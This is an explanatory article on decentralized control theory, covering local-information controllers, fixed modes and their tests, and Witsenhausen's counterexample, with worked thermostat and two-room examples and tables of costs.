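# Decentralized control theory and the limits of many controllers with local information

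## Controllers, feedback and who knows what

Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics concerned with steering systems that change over time. Its classical form assumes that one controller receives every measurement and controls the whole system. Decentralized control theory studies systems with several controllers, each of which receives only some of the measurements and acts on only part of the system. Mahajan, Martins and colleagues (2012), in *Information Structures in Optimal Decentralized Control*, give the power grid as an example: the decision center at each generator has only local readings, yet its choices can affect the entire grid. Mahajan and Mannan (2014), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, trace the field's beginnings to Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner's work on decisions inside organizations and Hans Witsenhausen's work on engineering systems that evolve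 over time.

### One room and one thermostat

A heated room illustrates most of the vocabulary. The room is the *plant*, the engineers' word for the system being controlled. The heater's output is the plant's *input*, and the thermometer's reading is the *measurement*. The *controller* is the rule that turns readings into heater settings. *Feedback* means that the measurement influences the input, which changes the next measurement. A timer that runs the heater from six to eight every morning uses no feedback, so it keeps to the same schedule even if someone leaves a window open.

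The plant's *state* is the set of numbers that, together with future inputs, determine how it will behave. In the simplest model of a room, the state is just the air temperature. A better model also includes the wall temperatures, because walls store heat and release it later. Even a thermostat that works perfectly measures only part of this state. Chandan (2013), in *Decentralized Thermal Control of Building Systems*, points out that thermostats measure only the air, which leaves the wall temperatures unknown, and that heat from people, lights and appliances is hard to predict.

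### Growth, decay and modes

Take the crude model first. Suppose the heater's usual output just holds the room at its target temperature. Let x be the gap between the actual temperature and the target, in degrees, and let u be the effect of any heating above or below the usual output, in degrees per hour. While u is zero, the gap follows the equation

x' = ax

where x' is the rate at which x changes and a is a constant of the room. The solution is x(t) = x(0)e^(at). If a is negative, the gap shrinks by itself. An ordinary room behaves like this, because a room that is too warm loses heat faster. If a is positive, the gap grows, as it might in a room full of computers that draw more power as they heat up. With a = 0.1 per hour, a gap of one degree becomes 2.7 degrees after ten hours and 11 degrees after a day.

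If the thermostat sets u = −kx, it cools the room in proportion to the excess. The equation becomes x' = ax − kx = (a − k)x, so feedback has changed the rate from a to a − k. With k = 0.3 the rate is −0.2 per hour, and the one-degree gap falls to about 0.14 degrees in ten hours. Any k above 0.1 makes the gap shrink toward zero. A *linear controller* is one whose action is a weighted sum of its observations. The rule u = −kx is the simplest case, with one observation and one weight. A thermostat that can only switch the heater fully on or off is not linear.

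Put a second, identical room behind a shared wall, and heat flows between the two in proportion to the difference in their temperatures:

x₁' = ax₁ + c(x₂ − x₁) + u₁

x₂' = ax₂ + c(x₁ − x₂) + u₂

If both heaters stay at their usual output, adding the two equations cancels the wall terms, and the sum x₁ + x₂ changes at the rate a. Subtracting them shows that the difference x₁ − x₂ changes at the rate a − 2c. The sum and difference are the plant's two *modes*, patterns of motion that each grow or die away at a fixed rate. With a = 0.1 and c = 0.2, the difference dies away at 0.3 per hour while the sum grows at 0.1. The wall evens out the temperatures of the two rooms but doesn't stop them from overheating together. Sunlight on one window sets off a little of both modes, so the plant is unstable if either one grows. To *stabilize* a plant is to choose controllers so that every mode dies away.

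Two separate thermostats can stabilize both rooms. If each follows u = −kx for its own room, both rates fall by k. One thermostat can also be enough. If only room 1 has cooling, the excess heat of room 2 reaches it through the wall, and with these numbers any k above 0.3 stabilizes both rooms. If the wall were perfectly insulated, no controller in room 1 could affect room 2.

### One controller under uncertainty

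Thermometers err and doors open. The usual way to model this is to let time run in steps and add noise:

xₜ₊₁ = αxₜ + uₜ + wₜ

yₜ = xₜ + vₜ

The term w stands for disturbances to the room and v for errors in the reading y; α has the same role as a above. The designer wants to keep the expected total of x² + ru² small. Squaring makes a two-degree gap count four times as much as a one-degree gap, and r sets how much heater use counts. When the equations are linear, the cost is quadratic and the noise is Gaussian (it follows the bell curve), the problem is called *linear-quadratic-Gaussian*, or LQG. *Survey of Decentralized Control Methods* (Athans, 1975) lists the assumptions of one-controller theory: the controller has the plant's equations, the probabilities of all the noise, a single cost to minimize, and perfect recall of every past measurement and action. Even under these assumptions,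 the calculations are generally very complex, and Athans names LQG as the exception.

In the LQG setting, a single controller with full memory can do no better than a linear rule. Because the noise is Gaussian, the best estimate of the state is a weighted sum of the readings so far, which a procedure called the Kalman filter updates at each step. Because the cost is quadratic, it splits into a part that comes from the error in the estimate and a part that depends on the estimate and the action. The best action is then the one that would be right if the estimate were exact, which is a fixed multiple of the estimate. The controller cannot do better by acting differently now to learn more for later. It has a record of its own actions, so it can subtract their effect from every later reading, and what remains is the same whatever it did.

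Engineers call this the separation principle because it lets them design the estimator and the control rule separately. Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, explain that it is harder to prove than it looks because the actions and the readings depend on each other. A nonlinear rule can make the signals in the loop non-Gaussian, which some early treatments overlooked. Their proof also covers nonlinear rules, provided that the feedback loop has exactly one outcome for each possible path of the noise.

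Subtracting past actions requires memory. In a model that Mahajan and colleagues take from Witsenhausen, a thermostat that acts at ten moments counts as ten decision makers, one per moment. Full memory means that each has all the information its predecessors had. Even a single thermostat that loses its records every night therefore counts as several controllers with different information.

### Several controllers with one goal

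If every room in a building has its own thermostat and the thermostats can't communicate, each has only *local information*, the part of the measurements that reaches it. The *information structure* specifies which controllers observe what and when, and which ones remember it or receive it from others. Mahajan and colleagues describe a range of information structures. At one end, every controller immediately gets all readings and all past actions, so together they amount to a single controller. In between, controllers may get each other's data some steps late, or exchange it only at fixed intervals. At the other end, they exchange nothing.

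Small changes to an information structure can have large effects. Athans describes a coordinator who receives a local controller's actions but not its measurements. Suppose the measurements so far are 6, 7, 8 and 9, and the right action is 1.234. The local controller can append a long run of zeros and then 6789 to that number. The extra digits are too small to disturb the plant, but the coordinator can read the measurements from them. If transmission is error-free, sharing actions alone is therefore almost as good as sharing everything. Athans takes this as a reason not to assume error-free transmission.

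The controllers in these problems share one objective, which makes each a *team problem*. Varaiya (1972), in *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems*, describes agents with partial information, partial control and a common utility function. Mahajan and Yüksel, in *Team Decision Theory*, add that team members also agree on how the system works, including the probabilities, and contrast teams with games, where goals may conflict. Any loss in a team problem therefore comes from what the members cannot observe or tell one another, not from selfishness.

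The loss is measured against the *centralized benchmark*, the best result one controller could achieve with all the measurements and all the controls. For example, suppose two rooms have gaps x₁ and x₂, which are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance one. Each thermostat reads only its own gap and makes one correction, u₁ or u₂, half of which carries over to the other room. The gap left in room 1 is then x₁ − u₁ − u₂/2, and likewise for room 2. The cost is the expected sum of the squares of the two remaining gaps.

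| What the thermostats do | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| Each removes its own gap in full | 0.5 |
| Each removes 80% of its own gap | 0.4 |
| One controller with both readings sets both corrections | 0 |

Under the best local rule, each thermostat corrects only eighty percent of its own error, to limit the effect on a neighbor whose reading it lacks. The remaining error of 0.4 is due to the missing reading. If only a tenth of each correction carried over, the remaining error would be about 0.02, and a thermostat that ignored its neighbor would do almost as well as one following the best local rule. Athans likewise says that feedback can absorb a weak interaction as one more disturbance, while a strong one causes severe deterioration.

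Having only local information does not always make control worse. If a cold night always produced the same gap in both rooms, each thermostat could infer the other's reading from its own, remove two thirds of the gap, and match the benchmark exactly. The benchmark is also not always the right design to build. Chandan accepts that a central controller with complete information would in theory run a building best, but warns that one faulty sensor can then disrupt the heating everywhere. Controlling groups of rooms separately contains the fault but loses some efficiency, so in the thesis Chandan looks for groupings that acceptably balance fault containment and efficiency.

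Linear rules are the best local rules in this two-room example. Mahajan and colleagues trace the general result to Radner: in an LQG team whose observations do not depend on anyone's actions, the best rules are weighted sums of the observations, plus at most a constant. If the thermostats act repeatedly, however, the reading in room 2 comes to depend on what the heater in room 1 did an hour ago, based on information that thermostat 2 never received. Thermostat 2 can then no longer subtract the effect of past actions. Athans reports that the separation principle fails in this case, even in the LQG setting. Linear rules remain optimal under some information structures, and *Joint Communication-Control Strategy Optimization with Partially Nested Information Structures* (2026) gives one sufficient condition: whenever one controller's action affects the information another will have, the other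 must also receive everything the first had when it acted.

### Can it be done, at what loss, and can anyone find out how?

With several controllers, three distinct questions are easy to confuse. The most basic is whether any local controllers can stabilize the plant. They could in the example of two rooms with a shared wall, but when the wall was perfectly insulated and only room 1 had cooling, no thermostat design would have worked.

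Even when local controllers can stabilize a system, the best of them can still perform worse than the centralized benchmark. A building's temperature can settle after every disturbance while the heaters waste a lot of fuel. In the two-room calculation, the loss was 0.4 under one information structure and zero under another, with the same wall and heaters.

Good controllers may be very hard to find even when they exist. A control rule must supply an action for every possible history of observations, and the histories keep getting longer. A single controller can often replace its history with a short summary. Mahajan and Mannan give the example of a device that sends data packets over a channel that is sometimes busy. The channel keeps its condition from one step to the next with probability 0.75, an attempt costs 0.4, a success earns 1, and the device learns the channel's condition only by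 transmitting. It needs to track only whether a packet is waiting and how likely the channel is to be busy. After a failed attempt, the best rule is to wait two steps and try again on the third, when the chance of a free channel has risen to about 0.44 and the expected reward just exceeds the cost. With a second device on the channel, the method no longer applies directly, because each device has to allow for packets it cannot observe and for what the other has inferred.

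In *A Convex Information Relaxation for Constrained Decentralized Control Design Problems*, Lin and Bitar (2017) study several controllers that must also keep the plant within fixed limits, and note that computing the best rules for such systems is intractable in general. They instead calculate a lower bound on the cost. If a set of controllers has a cost of 10 and the bound is 9, no other design can reduce the cost by more than a tenth, which may be enough for an engineer to stop looking for a better one.

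People and companies now hand work to AI systems. These systems all act on the same economy and society, but each has information about only a small part of them. If every person's AI system does what that person wants, do the people together control the result?

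## Fixed modes: an instability that no set of local controllers can remove

Neither separate thermostats nor one central controller could have controlled the temperature of the uncooled room behind the perfectly insulated wall. For some other plants, a single controller with all the measurements could stabilize the plant with a one-line rule, but separate controllers with local information cannot. In *On the stabilization of decentralized control systems*, Wang and Davison (1973) traced this failure to what they named *fixed modes* and worked out when local controllers can stabilize a linear plant.

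### Two stations and an overheating room

Return to the overheating room full of computers, and give it two controllers, or *stations*, as this literature calls them. Station 1 reads the room's temperature gap x but has no cooling. Station 2 runs the room's cooling but has no thermometer there. Station 1 can, however, warm or cool a pipe, and station 2 reads the pipe's temperature gap z. In suitable units of time,

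x' = x + u₂

z' = −z + u₁

Left alone, x grows at rate 1 and z dies away at rate 1.

Engineers shorten such equations by writing s for "the rate of change of". The second equation becomes (s + 1)z = u₁, or z = u₁/(s + 1), and the fraction 1/(s + 1) is the *transfer function* from u₁ to z. Similarly, x = u₂/(s − 1). The values of s that make a denominator zero are the rates of the modes, here 1 and −1. If a rate is a complex number, the mode oscillates, and the real part determines whether the oscillations grow or die away. The plant is stable when every rate has a negative real part.

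Suppose station 1 multiplies its reading by K₁ and station 2 multiplies its own by K₂. The rates of the whole system, controllers included, are then the solutions of

(s − 1)(s + 1) − K₁K₂ = 0

If K₁ and K₂ are constants, this equation becomes s² = 1 + K₁K₂. Its two solutions add up to zero, so they can't both have negative real parts. Constant weights can therefore change the unstable mode but can't stabilize the plant. With K₁K₂ = −5, for example, the rates are 2i and −2i, and the room's temperature oscillates forever.

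Memory solves the problem. A controller with memory has its own transfer function, and K₁K₂ = −20(s + 1)/(s + 10) works. Station 2 sets u₂ = z. Station 1 keeps a running average m of its readings, with m' = 10(x − m), and sets u₁ = −20(x − 0.9m), so it reacts mainly to recent changes. The memory adds a third mode, and the rates now solve (s + 1)(s² + 9s + 10) = 0, which gives −1, about −1.3 and about −7.7. Station 1 still has no direct effect on the room. It acts on the pipe only to give station 2 something to read, which is a simple case of the signalling discussed in the next section.

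Now replace the pipe with two pipes that cool at different speeds, and let station 2's instrument combine them into one reading y₂:

z₁' = −z₁ + u₁

z₂' = −2z₂ + u₁

y₂ = −2z₁ + 3z₂

The transfer function from u₁ to y₂ is −2/(s + 1) + 3/(s + 2), which equals (s − 1)/((s + 1)(s + 2)). The rates of the whole system now solve

(s − 1)[(s + 1)(s + 2) − K₁K₂] = 0

and s = 1 is a solution whatever K₁ and K₂ are. No weights and no amount of memory can remove it.

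If x grows like e^t, station 1's action also contains a term that grows like e^t, because a fixed linear rule can rescale such a signal but can't change its rate of growth. For an action of exactly e^t, z₁ settles to e^t/2 and z₂ to e^t/3, so the growing part of station 2's reading is (−2 × 1/2 + 3 × 1/3)e^t, which is zero. As the room overheats, the one instrument that could warn station 2 shows only transients, which carry no trace of the growth.

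A controller that could read station 1's thermometer and run station 2's cooling would need only the rule u₂ = −2x, which turns x' = x into x' = −x. The pipes settle by themselves, and the rule works with one pipe or two.

### Definition and theorem

Wang and Davison's definition covers any number of stations. Write the plant as x' = Ax + B₁u₁ + ... + B_N u_N, where x is now the list of all the state's numbers. The matrix A describes how the plant moves by itself, B_i describes where station i's actions enter, and station i reads y_i = C_i x. If every station follows a constant local rule u_i = K_i y_i, the matrix A becomes

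A + B₁K₁C₁ + ... + B_N K_N C_N

whose eigenvalues are the rates of the modes. A number is a *fixed mode* if it is an eigenvalue of this matrix for every choice of K₁ to K_N. Setting them all to zero is one of the choices, so a fixed mode is always one of the plant's own modes. With a single station, the fixed modes are those that its actions cannot affect or its readings cannot reveal. Wang and Davison accordingly described the idea as a generalization of these two older notions.

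Fixed modes are defined using only local controllers that apply constant weights to current readings and have no memory. The theorem shows that local controllers with memory cannot move these modes either, as long as they are linear and time-invariant, meaning that their rules don't change with time. With memory, such controllers can bring all the other modes as close as the designer likes to any chosen rates, provided that complex rates come in conjugate pairs. Linear, time-invariant local controllers can therefore stabilize a plant exactly when all its fixed modes are stable.

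In the one-pipe plant, constant weights moved the unstable mode but did not stabilize the plant. Because the mode moved, the theorem guarantees that some controller with memory can stabilize the plant. In the two-pipe plant, the mode at 1 never moved, so no set of linear local controllers can stabilize it.

Wang and Davison's 1973 proof left two steps unproven. They showed that adding memory to one part of the controller cannot move a fixed mode, but asserted without proof that the same holds when all parts have memory. They also showed how to move one non-fixed mode, and asserted that a single set of controllers could move all of them at once. Alavian and Rotkowitz (2014), in *Fixed Modes of Decentralized Systems with Arbitrary Information Structure*, proved the first claim by induction. They treat a controller that already has memory in k parts as part of the plant, then show that adding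 memory to one more part still cannot move a fixed mode.

Later that year, Alavian and Rotkowitz did the same for the second half in *Stabilizing Decentralized Systems with Arbitrary Information Structure*. Each round of their construction stabilizes at least one more unstable mode. It also has to keep the new controller's unstable modes distinct from those that remain in the loop. The 1973 paper does not include this condition, but they could not see how the induction would work without it.

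The two papers also generalize the theorem. Wang and Davison assumed that each station uses only its own readings. Alavian and Rotkowitz let any list specify which measurements each control input may use, so two stations may share one thermometer while a third has its own. Adding a measurement to an input's list can remove fixed modes but never create them. In *Constructive Stabilization and Pole Placement by Arbitrary Decentralized Architectures* (2017), they combined the two halves into a single proof.

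### Testing for a fixed mode

The definition involves infinitely many choices of weights, but in practice one random choice is nearly always enough to identify the fixed modes. An engineer can draw the weights at random, recompute the modes and note which ones did not move. As Alavian and Rotkowitz point out, weights that leave a non-fixed mode in place are so rare that a random choice avoids them with probability one.

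Anderson and Clements (1981), in *Algebraic Characterization of Fixed Modes in Decentralized Control*, gave an exact test that requires no choice of weights. Saberi, Stoorvogel and Sannuti (2004), in *Decentralized control with input saturation*, state it for any number of stations. For a plant with n state variables, a mode λ is fixed if no station's actions can affect it, or if no station's readings reveal it. Otherwise it is fixed exactly when the stations can be split into two groups for which the matrix

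[ λI − A, B of the first group ]

[ C of the second group, 0 ]

has rank less than n. (I is the identity matrix, and the rank is the number of independent rows.) The matrix combines what the first group can do with what the second group can read. A low rank means that from this combination the mode is neither controllable nor observable, and that signals growing at its rate do not get from the first group's actions to the second group's readings.

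For the two-pipe plant, take λ = 1, with station 1 as the first group and station 2 as the second. The rows of the matrix are (0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0, 1), (0, 0, 3, 1) and (0, −2, 3, 0). The last row is the third minus the second, so the rank is 2. This is less than the number of state variables, which is three, so the mode is fixed. For the one-pipe plant, the rows are (0, 0, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 0). The rank is again 2, but this plant has only two state variables, so the mode is free.

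There are two ways to divide two stations into the two groups, but more than a million ways to divide twenty. Engineers therefore have reason to prefer random weights on large plants.

### A missing path and an exact cancellation

A mode can be fixed for two different reasons. In the two-pipe plant, station 1's actions reach station 2, but the mode at 1 is fixed because two contributions to one reading cancel exactly. If the pipes were removed, nothing station 1 does would affect what station 2 reads, and the mode at 1 would be fixed because a path is missing.

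With no path, no controller of any kind can stabilize the room's temperature. Suppose the room starts one degree too warm on one day and one degree too cold on another, with everything else the same. Station 2 gets the same readings on both days, so it applies the same cooling. That cooling cancels out of the difference between the two temperatures, which starts at two degrees and grows as 2e^t. The temperature therefore diverges on at least one of the days.

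Lavaei and Aghdam give a three-station example of each kind in *Stabilization of decentralized control systems by means of periodic feedback*, with modes at 1, −2 and −3. In both, only station 1 can detect the unstable mode at 1, and only stations 2 and 3 can act on it. In the first plant, station 1's actions affect only the mode at −3, which the other two stations can't detect. The mode at 1 stays fixed even if the plant's nonzero entries are replaced with any other nonzero numbers. In the second plant, station 1's actions reach the other stations through two modes whose effects cancel at s = 1, much as the two pipes do. Changing one measurement weight at station 2 is enough to free the mode at 1.

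Slight changes to the plant remove an exact cancellation but don't create a missing path. If the weight 3 in the two-pipe plant were 2.9, an action of e^t would leave a signal of about −0.03e^t in station 2's reading, and the theorem would guarantee a set of stabilizing controllers. No real plant has weights of exactly −2 and 3, which might suggest that cancellations don't matter in practice.

Even a near-cancellation makes the plant hard to control. If the weight is 3 − ε, where ε is a small positive number, then under any pair of linear, time-invariant controllers that stabilizes the plant, some oscillating error in station 1's thermometer will produce swings in its readings at least 1/ε times as large as the error. This follows from a standard bound on feedback loops. The factor is at least 10 for a weight of 2.9 and at least 100 for 2.99, compared with 1 under the central rule u₂ = −2x.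 A test for fixed modes gives only a yes or a no, so it does not measure the difficulty of the control problem, which grows without limit as the cancellation becomes exact.

Controllers that change with time can also avoid an exact cancellation. In *Time-Varying Feedback Laws for Decentralized Control*, Anderson and Moore (1981) let the weights at all stations but one vary periodically. The remaining station can then observe and control the plant, even if the plant has fixed modes, provided the station has the rules the others follow.

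The two-pipe plant illustrates this. Its pipes cancel a signal only if it grows smoothly as e^t. Suppose station 1 updates its action once per doubling time of x, about 0.69 units, and holds it constant in between. If it sets u₁ = x at each update, its action is a staircase with steps of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. After the transients, z₁ is a third of x at each update and z₂ is three fourteenths of x. Station 2's reading is then (−2/3 + 9/14)x = −x/42, which is faint but proportional to the temperature station 2 needs. If the pipes are missing, no change in timing helps, because no signal gets through.

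### What no local controller of any kind can remove

In *Stabilization of Decentralized Control Systems*, Gong and Aldeen (1997) report confusion in the literature about which fixed modes such methods can remove. To settle the question, they allowed each station to use any control law, including nonlinear and time-varying ones, that depends only on time and the station's own past readings and actions.

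Gong and Aldeen's method starts by drawing an arrow from station i to station j if i's actions affect j's readings. Stations that can all influence one another, directly or through other stations, form a *strongly connected* group. The method then treats each group as one large station whose members share all their readings. The fixed modes of this simplified system are the *quotient fixed modes*. In their example with five stations, the arrows run from 1 to 2 and 3, from 2 to 3, from 3 to 1 and 4, and between 4 and 5 both ways. Stations 1, 2 and 3 form one group, and 4 and 5 form the other. Influence passes from the first group to the second but not back.

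Gong and Aldeen proved that some set of local controllers can stabilize a plant exactly when the plant has no unstable quotient fixed mode. Controllers within a strongly connected group can communicate through the plant instead of over a separate line. Influence between groups runs only one way, so the signals a group receives from other groups carry no information about its own part of the plant, and it can treat them as a disturbance. Each group must therefore be able to detect and affect every unstable mode in its own part.

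The two-pipe plant is strongly connected because station 1 affects station 2's reading through the pipes and station 2 affects station 1's through the room. If the two stations shared their readings, they would act as the central controller, which can stabilize the plant, so the plant has no unstable quotient fixed mode. Without the pipes, the stations form two separate groups. One can detect the unstable mode and the other can act on it, but neither can do both.

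| Link from station 1 to station 2 | Constant local weights | Linear, time-invariant local controllers with memory | Local controllers of any kind | One controller with both readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pipe | Cannot stabilize | Can | Can | Can |
| Two pipes that cancel | Cannot | Cannot | Can | Can |
| No pipe | Cannot | Cannot | Cannot | Can |

The controllers in the third column can be simple. Lavaei and Aghdam proved that when a plant's modes are all different and none is zero, the quotient fixed modes are exactly those caused by a missing path. For such plants, ordinary linear controllers that measure and act at regular intervals free all the other fixed modes, for almost every interval length. *Structurally quotient fixed modes* (Ramos, Aguiar and Pequito, 2021) gives a test for quotient fixed modes that uses graphs of the plant's connections, which is useful when an engineer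 knows how the parts are connected but has no reliable numbers.

### Running the whole plant from one station

Corfmat and Morse (1976), in *Decentralized control of linear multivariable systems*, studied strongly connected plants in which every station but one follows a constant local rule. As Ravi, Rosenthal and Wang (1995) restate the result in *On Decentralized Dynamic Pole Placement and Feedback Stabilization*, such rules can make the entire plant controllable and observable from the remaining station exactly when there are no fixed modes. The remaining station can then place all the modes as an ordinary central controller would.

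The one-pipe solution already had this form. Station 2 followed the constant rule u₂ = z, which passed the pipe's temperature on to the cooling. For station 1, the pipe, station 2 and the room then formed a single plant with one input and one output, which it stabilized alone. In this arrangement, signals travel between stations through the plant itself, and the other stations do little more than relay them.

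The Corfmat-Morse strategy can require more memory than necessary. Ravi and colleagues consider plants with seven state variables and two stations, each with two measurements and two inputs. For almost all such plants, constant weights at both stations are enough to place every mode, but the Corfmat-Morse strategy would need a controller with at least three memory variables at one station. However, Ravi and colleagues don't expect their procedure, which requires solving a large set of polynomial equations, to be useful for designing controllers.

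### Cost, limits and the designer

All these theorems concern existence. If the fixed modes are stable, some set of local controllers stabilizes the plant, but the theorems do not determine how much control effort this takes. In the one-pipe plant, station 1 responds to a sudden gap of one degree with an initial action of −20, because its signal has to pass through a sluggish pipe, while the central rule responds with −2.

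Real equipment may not be able to act that strongly. Saberi and colleagues studied stations whose actions have a maximum size, and asked when local controllers can bring the plant back from any starting point in a given region, however large. Besides having stable fixed modes, the plant must have no mode that grows exponentially by itself. In the overheating room, if the cooling has a maximum strength of 1, x keeps growing from any value above 1, even at full cooling and with perfect information. A central controller faces the same limit, so decentralization does not cause this part of the difficulty.

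The theorems also don't specify who chooses the controllers' rules, but the proofs rely on someone who knows the whole plant. The design is therefore centralized, even though each controller uses only local information once it is running. Alavian and Rotkowitz's algorithm starts from the complete matrices A, B and C and adds controllers one at a time, each designed for the plant as modified by the earlier ones. Designing the controller for Anderson and Moore's remaining station likewise requires the rules of all the others.

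Separate design can fail badly even when the engineers share a goal. Suppose station 2's engineer reverses a sign convention and sets u₂ = −z, while station 1 keeps the rule that worked before. The product K₁K₂ changes sign, one of the rates becomes about 2.6, and the room overheats more than twice as fast as it would with no controllers. Neither rule is wrong on its own. Station 1's engineer could fix the problem by reversing the sign there too, but if station 2's engineer switched back at the same time, the signs would still be mismatched and the room would still overheat.

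Communication is the usual remedy for unstable fixed modes. *A graph-informed regret metric for optimal distributed control* (2025) recommends enriching the information structure before optimizing performance, and *Distributed Observer and Controller Design for Linear Systems* (2025) describes how stations can avoid the limit altogether by exchanging information. However, according to *Distributed Output-Feedback Control for Linear Multichannel Systems* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), sending measurements to neighbors may leave fixed modes in place even if messages can eventually travel between any two stations. Each station sends only its own measurements, so a station further along the network still lacks the reading it needs. Sharing the controllers' internal memory solves this problem if that memory is large enough.

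In Zhao and colleagues' method, the stations share estimates of the plant's state but keep their actions and rules private. Each station treats the effect of the others' actions as an unknown disturbance. The method works for any rules within a family agreed in advance, so one station can change its rule without telling the rest. But a central calculation still has to determine the family, the settings of every estimator and how strongly neighbors correct one another's estimates.

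## Witsenhausen's counterexample: two controllers that share a goal but not their observations

*Signalling* means acting on the plant partly so that another controller can learn from the effect, as station 1 did with its pipe. Hans Witsenhausen's 1968 paper, *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, describes a problem with no instability, in which two controllers act once each. Signalling still greatly affects how well they do, and nobody has found the best pair of rules.

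### Two heaters, one room

Suppose a room starts X₀ degrees away from its target, where X₀ is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Controller 1 has a perfect thermometer but pays for its heating and cooling. It reads X₀ and changes the temperature by U₁. Controller 2 heats and cools for free but has a poor thermometer, which gives it one reading, Y, of the gap that controller 1 left:

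X₁ = X₀ + U₁

Y = X₁ + V

X₂ = X₁ − U₂

The noise V is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation one, and it is independent of X₀. U₁ can depend only on X₀, and U₂ only on Y. Both controllers want to minimize

J = k²E[U₁²] + E[X₂²]

where E stands for the expected value and k² is the price of controller 1's effort.

Witsenhausen's problem is an LQG team problem. Linear rules are optimal for a single controller with full memory and for the teams that Radner's theorem covers, so it was natural to conjecture that they are optimal for every LQG team. Witsenhausen's problem is almost the smallest possible test of this conjecture, because Y depends on U₁ and controller 2 does not have the reading that controller 1 used to choose U₁.

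Controller 2's half of the problem is simple because, whatever rule controller 1 follows, the best U₂ is the expected value of X₁ given Y. The second term of the cost is then the mean squared error of that estimate. Controller 1 can reduce this error by making X₁ small, which leaves little to estimate, or by making X₁ easy to recognize through the noise. In *Information embedding and the triple role of control*, Grover, Wagner and Sahai (2013) describe the dual role of control actions as reducing the immediate cost and making the state easier to estimate.

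Witsenhausen proved that a best pair of rules exists and that its cost is at most the smaller of 1 and k²σ², a result restated in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous, 2025). The bound comes from two simple policies. If controller 1 does nothing, controller 2's mean squared error is less than the noise variance, which is 1. If controller 1 removes the whole gap, its effort costs k²σ² and controller 2 has nothing left to estimate.

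### The best linear pair

Most work on the problem uses k = 0.2 and σ = 5, so k²σ² = 1 and the two crude policies have almost the same cost.

If controller 2 also had the reading X₀, controller 1 would leave the room alone and controller 2 would set U₂ = X₀, removing the gap without penalty. The centralized benchmark is therefore zero.

With a linear rule, controller 1 sets X₁ = tX₀, where t is a fixed fraction. Its expected control cost is 0.04 × 25(1 − t)², or (1 − t)². Controller 2 then estimates X₁, a Gaussian variable with variance 25t², through noise of variance 1, which leaves a mean squared error of 25t²/(1 + 25t²). Zhu and Başar (2026) solved this case exactly in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*. The lowest total cost is 1 − k² = 0.96, and two values of t achieve it.

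| Share of the gap that controller 1 removes | Cost of effort | Remaining error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| 4.2% | 0.002 | 0.958 | 0.960 |
| 70% | 0.486 | 0.697 | 1.182 |
| 95.8% | 0.918 | 0.042 | 0.960 |
| All | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The intermediate strategy is the worst of the five. Shrinking a Gaussian gap barely helps controller 2 until the gap is smaller than the noise, and by then controller 1 has already used most of the control effort needed to eliminate it.

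In the rows for 4.2%, 70% and 95.8%, neither controller can lower the cost by changing only its own rule. This holds even for the pair with a cost of 1.182, which is worse than doing nothing. Two controllers that take turns improving their rules can therefore get stuck at a bad pair. Telsang and colleagues derived equations for this kind of mutual best response and concluded that the equations have a unique solution, but all three linear pairs satisfy them.

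### Moving the gap to plus or minus four

Now let controller 1 use a rule that is not linear. If X₀ is positive it moves the gap to h, and if X₀ is negative it moves the gap to −h. The distance it has to cover is the difference between |X₀| and h, so the expected squared effort is

h² − 2hE|X₀| + σ²

For a zero-mean Gaussian X₀, E|X₀| is σ√(2/π), which is about 3.99 here. With h = 4, the expected squared effort is about 9.08, which adds 0.363 to the objective at a weight of 0.04.

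Controller 2 now has only two possibilities to tell apart, so it can set U₂ to 4 when Y is positive and to −4 when Y is negative. It guesses wrong only if the noise exceeds four standard deviations in the wrong direction, which has a probability of about 0.00003. A wrong guess leaves a gap of 8, or 64 when squared, so mistakes add about 0.002 to the expected cost. The total is about 0.365, compared with 0.96 for the best linear pair, so the conjecture is false.

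Controller 2 can do slightly better when Y is close to zero and the sign is in doubt by using the expected value of X₁ given Y. This is h·tanh(hY), which moves smoothly from −h to h, and the remaining error is h²(1 − E[tanh²(h(h + V))]). A larger h makes the two values easier to tell apart, but beyond 3.99 it also takes more effort. Zhu and Başar put the lowest total at about 0.3648, at an h of about 4.05.

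After controller 1 acts, the gap is still about four degrees, so most of the correction is left to controller 2, which can make it without penalty once it has the sign of the gap. Controller 1 therefore uses its effort to make the sign easier to detect, whereas a linear rule can only shrink the gap.

### More levels and sloping steps

The two-value rule wastes effort on some gaps, because it has to widen a gap of 0.1 by 3.9 degrees and narrow a gap of 12 by 8. Using more levels makes these adjustments smaller. Suppose controller 1 rounds X₀ to the nearest multiple of 6.8, and controller 2 rounds its reading in the same way. The mean squared rounding error is 6.8²/12, or about 3.85, which contributes 0.154 to the cost function. Noise of more than 3.4 in either direction makes controller 2 choose the wrong level, and these mistakes add 0.031, for a total of about 0.185. Spacing the levels more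 closely would save effort but cause more mistakes.

Careful numerical searches have improved on this only a little. *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Kron, Gattami and colleagues, 2012) lists the successive record low costs for the standard parameter values. Witsenhausen's own rule, with h = 5, has a cost of 0.404. Bansal and Başar reduced this to 0.365 by choosing a better h. Deng and Ho reached 0.193 with more levels, Baglietto and colleagues 0.1701, Lee and colleagues 0.1673, and Li and colleagues 0.16708.

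Kron and colleagues reached a cost of 0.16692. They found the best rule for controller 1 given controller 2's rule, then the reverse, and repeated this until the cost stopped falling. To avoid stopping at a poor solution, they began with a high weight on effort, k = 3, and lowered it in stages to k = 0.2, starting each stage from the previous solution. Steps appeared in controller 1's rule when k was between 0.4 and 0.6. Their solutions with six, seven and eight levels differ in cost by less than 0.00003. Later searches, including one by Tseng and Tang in 2017, found slightly better rules, but the best known cost is still about 0.167.

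In the best solutions, the steps slope slightly upward. Within one step, controller 2's estimate is nearly a constant c, so controller 1 should choose X₁ to minimize k²(X₁ − X₀)² + (X₁ − c)². This gives X₁ = (k²X₀ + c)/(1 + k²), a line with slope k²/(1 + k²), or about 0.04 for the standard numbers. Moving X₁ all the way to c would increase the first term slightly more than it would reduce the second.

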